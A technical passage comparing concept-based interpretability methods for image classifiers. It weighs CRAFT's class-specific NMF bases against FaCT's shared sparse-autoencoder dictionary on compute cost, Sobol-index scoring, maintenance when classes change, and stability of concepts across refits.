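Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared their dictionary with CRAFT, for which they fitted 16 concepts to each ImageNet class. The table compares the two for the last block of a ResNet-50, where each activation vector has 2,048 numbers.

| | CRAFT | FaCT |
|---|---|---|
| Total concepts | 16,000 | 16,384 |
| Fits | 1,000 small ones | 1 large one |
| Training data | 600 samples per class | Up to 170 GB of activation vectors |
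| Concepts fitted to each vector | 16 | 16,384, of which 16 stay active |

With CRAFT's usual 25 concepts per class, the total would be 25,000. CRAFT's total includes repeats, such as the separate floors for basketball and volleyball, and FaCT's may include dead concepts, so neither is the number of distinct, usable concepts. Finding the repeats among 16,000 CRAFT concepts means comparing about 128 million pairs from different classes. A computer can do that quickly, but people still have to decide which similar pairs are the same concept. In either design, naming 16,000 concepts at one minute each would take 267 hours.

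The methods differ more in the computation needed for fitting. Comparing one activation vector with 16 concepts takes about 33,000 multiplications, while comparing it with 16,384 takes about 34 million. CRAFT also fits each class independently, so the fits can run in parallel or only when needed. A user interested in two classes can fit just 32 concepts, whereas FaCT's dictionary has to be trained on all the classes before it can explain any of them. Trying every combination of the settings described earlier takes 12 training runs per layer.

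Fitting one NMF to all of ImageNet would be awkward because of the dataset's size. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that NMF and K-means usually have no built-in way to learn from small batches, whereas SAEs train in batches like any other network. This is a practical reason large shared dictionaries tend to be SAEs.

The 170 GB is temporary storage for training, and it would be larger if FaCT didn't sample positions. Two blocks before the end of a ResNet-50, each image has 784 positions with 512 four-byte numbers each, so storing every position for 1.23 million images would take about 2 terabytes. The finished dictionary for the last block, including its encoder, takes only about 270 MB. CRAFT's 16,000 concepts take about 130 MB, and the data used to fit one class can be deleted before fitting the next.

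FaCT also adds a little time to every prediction, even when the explanation isn't used. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues timed DenseNet-121 on 50,000 images. The B-cos network took 104 seconds, and FaCT took 108 to 112 seconds depending on the layer, which is less than 0.2 milliseconds extra per image. CRAFT adds nothing to prediction time because it leaves the classifier unchanged, but each explanation requires solving a least-squares problem.

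### The cost of Sobol indices

Scoring the concepts can take far more computation than finding them. With *r* concepts and two tables of *N* random masks, the Sobol estimator needs *N*(*r* + 2) runs of the later layers, *h*, per image. CRAFT reports only total indices, which don't need the outputs for the second table, so *N*(*r* + 1) runs would be enough. For 16 concepts and *N* = 32, this would reduce the number of runs only slightly, from 576 to 544.

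| Concepts scored | *N* | Runs of *h* per image |
|---|---|---|
| 16, for one class | 32 | 576 |
| 16 for each of 1,000 classes | 32 | 576,000 |
| 8,192 shared | 4 | 32,776 |
| 16,384 shared | 32 | 524,352 |

Scoring all 1,000 class-specific bases on one image would take slightly more computation than scoring the whole shared dictionary with the same *N*. Each run of *h* produces every logit, so one set of runs on the shared dictionary gives indices for all 1,000 classes. CRAFT needs little computation because users normally score one class at a time.

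A shared dictionary also doesn't need all those runs. Multiplying a coefficient of zero by a random number leaves it at zero, so concepts that are inactive in an image have an index of zero and can be skipped. In the last block of a ResNet-50, at most 784 of FaCT's concepts are active in one image, which lowers the number of runs from 524,352 to 25,152 or fewer. The reduction could be much smaller at early layers, where an image can activate far more of the dictionary.

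FaCT's own way of scoring concepts avoids this sampling, because one backward pass calculates every concept's contribution to a chosen logit, however large the dictionary is. At the speed of the timing test, Sobol scoring of 8,192 concepts at *N* = 4 would take up to 73 seconds per image, or about eight hours for the 400 images in FaCT's deletion test. The actual time should be shorter because the masked runs skip the early layers.

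A class-specific basis doesn't require Sobol indices either. At the penultimate layer, Fel and colleagues showed that scores requiring much less compute are optimal on the three tests described earlier. At earlier layers, multiplying each coefficient by its gradient gives an approximation, but still takes only one backward pass. The compute spent on Sobol indices therefore comes from CRAFT's scoring method, which users can replace without refitting its concepts.

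### Adding, removing and changing classes

Suppose an engineer adds "badminton" to a classifier that already recognises basketball and volleyball. If the layers before the concepts stay frozen, CRAFT needs one new fit, for badminton, and the old concept vectors still describe the same activations. But CRAFT selects images by predicted class, and the new classifier may label some photographs "badminton" that the old one labelled "volleyball". The volleyball basis would then come from a partly outdated set of images, so it may also be worth refitting the classes most similar to the new one.

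With a shared basis, the engineer would check whether the existing concepts cover the new class. In the earlier invented example, the shared concepts are floor, hoop and net. Suppose each activation has a fourth number that responds only to shuttlecocks, and badminton supplies five floor crops, four net crops and one shuttlecock crop. The existing concepts rebuild nine of the ten crops perfectly, so the squared error is only 10%, but the crop they fail to rebuild shows the shuttlecock, the one thing that separates badminton from volleyball.

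A good check would look at which crops have the largest errors and whether replacing activations with their reconstructions changes the predictions. If the basis has no concept for the shuttlecock, a post hoc explanation will be incomplete. In a classifier such as FaCT, the later layers would receive no information about the shuttlecock, so the network could also fail to recognise badminton. A new class-specific basis can miss the shuttlecock too if it has only two concepts.

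If coverage is poor, the engineer can retrain the dictionary or freeze it and add a few concepts fitted to what it misses. Freezing keeps the old concepts and their names, but FaCT limits how many concepts can be active at each position, so new ones could displace old ones and change existing predictions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did not test either approach on new classes. For birds, they trained a separate, smaller dictionary on a different network, so their results don't show whether an ImageNet dictionary would cover new species.

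Classifiers with text-based concepts can avoid some of this work. Discover-then-Name keeps its dictionary and trains only a new linear classifier. ALBM can estimate weights for a class that has no training images, though its accuracy on unseen birds was low. But a classifier can become very large if its pool of descriptions grows with every class. If each class adds 55 descriptions and has a weight for every description in the pool, going from 1,000 to 2,000 classes raises the number of weights from 55 million to 220 million.

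Removing a class is easy with CRAFT because each class has its own basis, which can be deleted without affecting the others. In a shared dictionary, other classes may use the same concepts, so deleting them could damage other explanations or, in FaCT, other predictions. Keeping them is safer, even if a few are no longer useful. If the class's images must be withdrawn, for example because patients revoke consent, the shared dictionary would have to be retrained to remove the images' influence.

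Rare classes are a problem for both designs. Fel and colleagues warn in the CRAFT paper that factorization needs enough samples of a class to find relevant concepts. Taking more crops from the same ten photographs adds rows to the table but few new scenes. A shared dictionary can describe a rare class with parts learned from common ones, such as wheels or fur, but it may leave out a part that only the rare class has.

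None of these shortcuts works if the engineer retrains the layers that come before the concepts. The activations then change for every class, so the engineer has to check both designs and probably refit them from the beginning. *Concepts from Representations*, which introduced a classifier called PCBM-ReD, reports a related finding that accuracy was lower when the concepts came from a different image encoder than the one used for classification.

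### Whether a second fit finds the same concepts

Refitting a basis can change its concepts even if the network and images stay the same. To measure this, researchers pair each concept in one dictionary with a concept in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. If *w*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ′ are the paired vectors, then

stability = (1/*r*) Σᵢ cos(*w*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ′)

A score of 1 means both fits found the same directions. FaCT's scores of 0.76 and 0.70, given earlier, compare dictionaries with different limits on active concepts, so they don't measure the effect of changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

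*Archetypal SAE* does measure this. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary four times on ImageNet activations from the vision model DINOv2, changing only the random seed. The table compares dictionaries with 2,000 concepts. "Variance explained" is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
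| SAE with TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Stability is an average cosine over pairs of concepts from different runs, so a score of about 0.5 doesn't by itself show how many concepts survive a new run. Half the pairs could have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0, which would fit Fel and colleagues' rough interpretation that half of the concepts survive and half are new. But every pair could also have a cosine of 0.5. No concept would then survive intact, and someone would have to recheck all the names.

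The two NMF variants are stable even though they, like all the dictionaries in the table, are shared across classes. Instability therefore comes from how ordinary SAEs are trained rather than from sharing concepts. Both variants differ slightly from CRAFT's method, however, because semi-NMF allows negative numbers in the concept vectors and convex NMF builds each concept from a weighted average of the data.

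The unifying study by Fel and colleagues directly measured the instability of CRAFT's kind of NMF, with scores of 0.14 to 0.17 across three networks for subsets of 1,000 images. If the score is 1 minus the average cosine, the average cosines were about 0.83 to 0.86. The study used 16,000 images per class, but ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so many of the images were probably crops of the same photographs. A subset of 1,000 images could therefore come from fewer than 1,000 photographs. The study doesn't report how stability changes with only a few hundred photographs.

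*CPG-PAD* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fake faces shown to face-recognition cameras, used Semi-NMF to find 15 concepts for each class and compared individual concepts across three settings. The average cosine was 97.1% for the five best-matched concepts but 84.4% for all 15, so a high average for the best matches can hide less stable concepts. The three random seeds added no variation because the method always started from the same K-means solution. If the average includes comparisons between seeds, a quarter of all comparisons are between identical results, and the average for all 15 concepts across different settings would be about 79%.

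NMF does depend on its starting point in other cases. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) applied it directly to photographs of faces and found that different seeds led to different solutions. In FACE, Bhusal and colleagues instead calculate the starting tables from a singular value decomposition of the activations. This makes reruns on the same data repeatable, but the concepts may still change if the images change.

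Class-specific bases are easier to maintain, mainly because refitting one leaves the other 999 unchanged. Retraining a shared SAE to add one class can change concepts unrelated to that class. Engineers can save each dictionary with the network it describes, match old concepts to new ones after retraining, and recheck the example images before reusing a name. Starting from the old dictionary instead of random weights might preserve more concepts, but that would need testing.

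### Keeping concepts close to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its concept vectors anywhere in activation space. The archetypal SAE instead makes every concept a weighted average of real activations. If *C* is a table of representative activations, with one per row, the dictionary is

*D* = *VC*

where each row of *V* contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and each row of *D* is a concept. With the representatives (6, 3, 4, 1) and (2, 0, 1, 0), for example, a concept could lie halfway between them at (4, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5), but it could not be (0, 0, 0, 5). Fel and colleagues use 32,000 K-means cluster centres as the representatives. The relaxed version in the table also lets each concept move a short distance away from its weighted average, which helps it reconstruct activations almost as well as the TopK SAE.

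This stability requires more computation during training. A dictionary of 16,384 concepts would need 524 million weights in *V*, compared with 34 million numbers in an ordinary ResNet-50 dictionary of the same size. K-means clustering also adds a step. After training, though, one can calculate *D* and discard *V*, so predictions and explanations need not be slower.

The high stability score may also overstate how well individual concepts persist. A single direction accounts for about 17% of the total squared length of the relaxed dictionary's concept vectors, compared with less than 1% for the TopK SAE. Vectors that share a direction are easier to match, even if they represent different things. Fel and colleagues treat this overlap as a sign of useful structure. Comparing the score with that of randomly paired concepts from the same dictionaries would show how much the overlap raises it.

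Stable concepts can also be wrong, since a method could return the same meaningless directions every time. A separate test used collages of known objects and gave each method as many concepts as there were objects. With ResNet activations, the best single concept for each object detected its presence with average accuracies of 96% for the relaxed archetypal SAE, 82% for the TopK SAE and 83% for Semi-NMF. These results are encouraging, but the collages were artificial and had at most 20 kinds of object, far fewer than an ImageNet dictionary must represent.

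### Whether more classes need more concepts

A shared basis would be easier to maintain if its size didn't have to grow with the number of classes. *Concepts from Representations* reports that accuracy nearly stopped improving at 300 concepts, that even 50 gave reasonable accuracy, and that the number needed did not depend on the number of classes. The experiment covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes, but not ImageNet. The published curve averages the three datasets, so readers can't check whether each levels off at the same point.

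PCBM-ReD rebuilds CLIP's image vector from concept vectors and classifies the reconstruction. The number of concepts it needs should have some limit, because it keeps only linearly independent ones, and vectors of 768 numbers allow at most 768 of them. With 768, it can rebuild every image vector exactly, whether the task has ten classes or 1,000. But any 768 linearly independent directions could also do this, as with the random words described earlier.

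For its main results, PCBM-ReD used the best number of concepts per image found in a search starting from 650. The resulting accuracy of 84.5% on ImageNet, slightly above the 83.9% of a linear classifier on CLIP's features, therefore doesn't show that 300 concepts are enough for 1,000 classes.

Evidence from other classifiers is mixed. QPM used 50 unnamed features for both CUB and ImageNet after retraining the network, while M-CBM left the network unchanged and used nearly ten times as many concepts for ImageNet as for CUB.

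A small final bottleneck gives readers of the explanations fewer concepts to learn, but it doesn't remove the work of naming the full set. PCBM-ReD first trains an SAE with four times as many concepts as the image vector has numbers, or 3,072 for a vector of 768. Language models then propose and score ten names for each concept before the method chooses which to keep.
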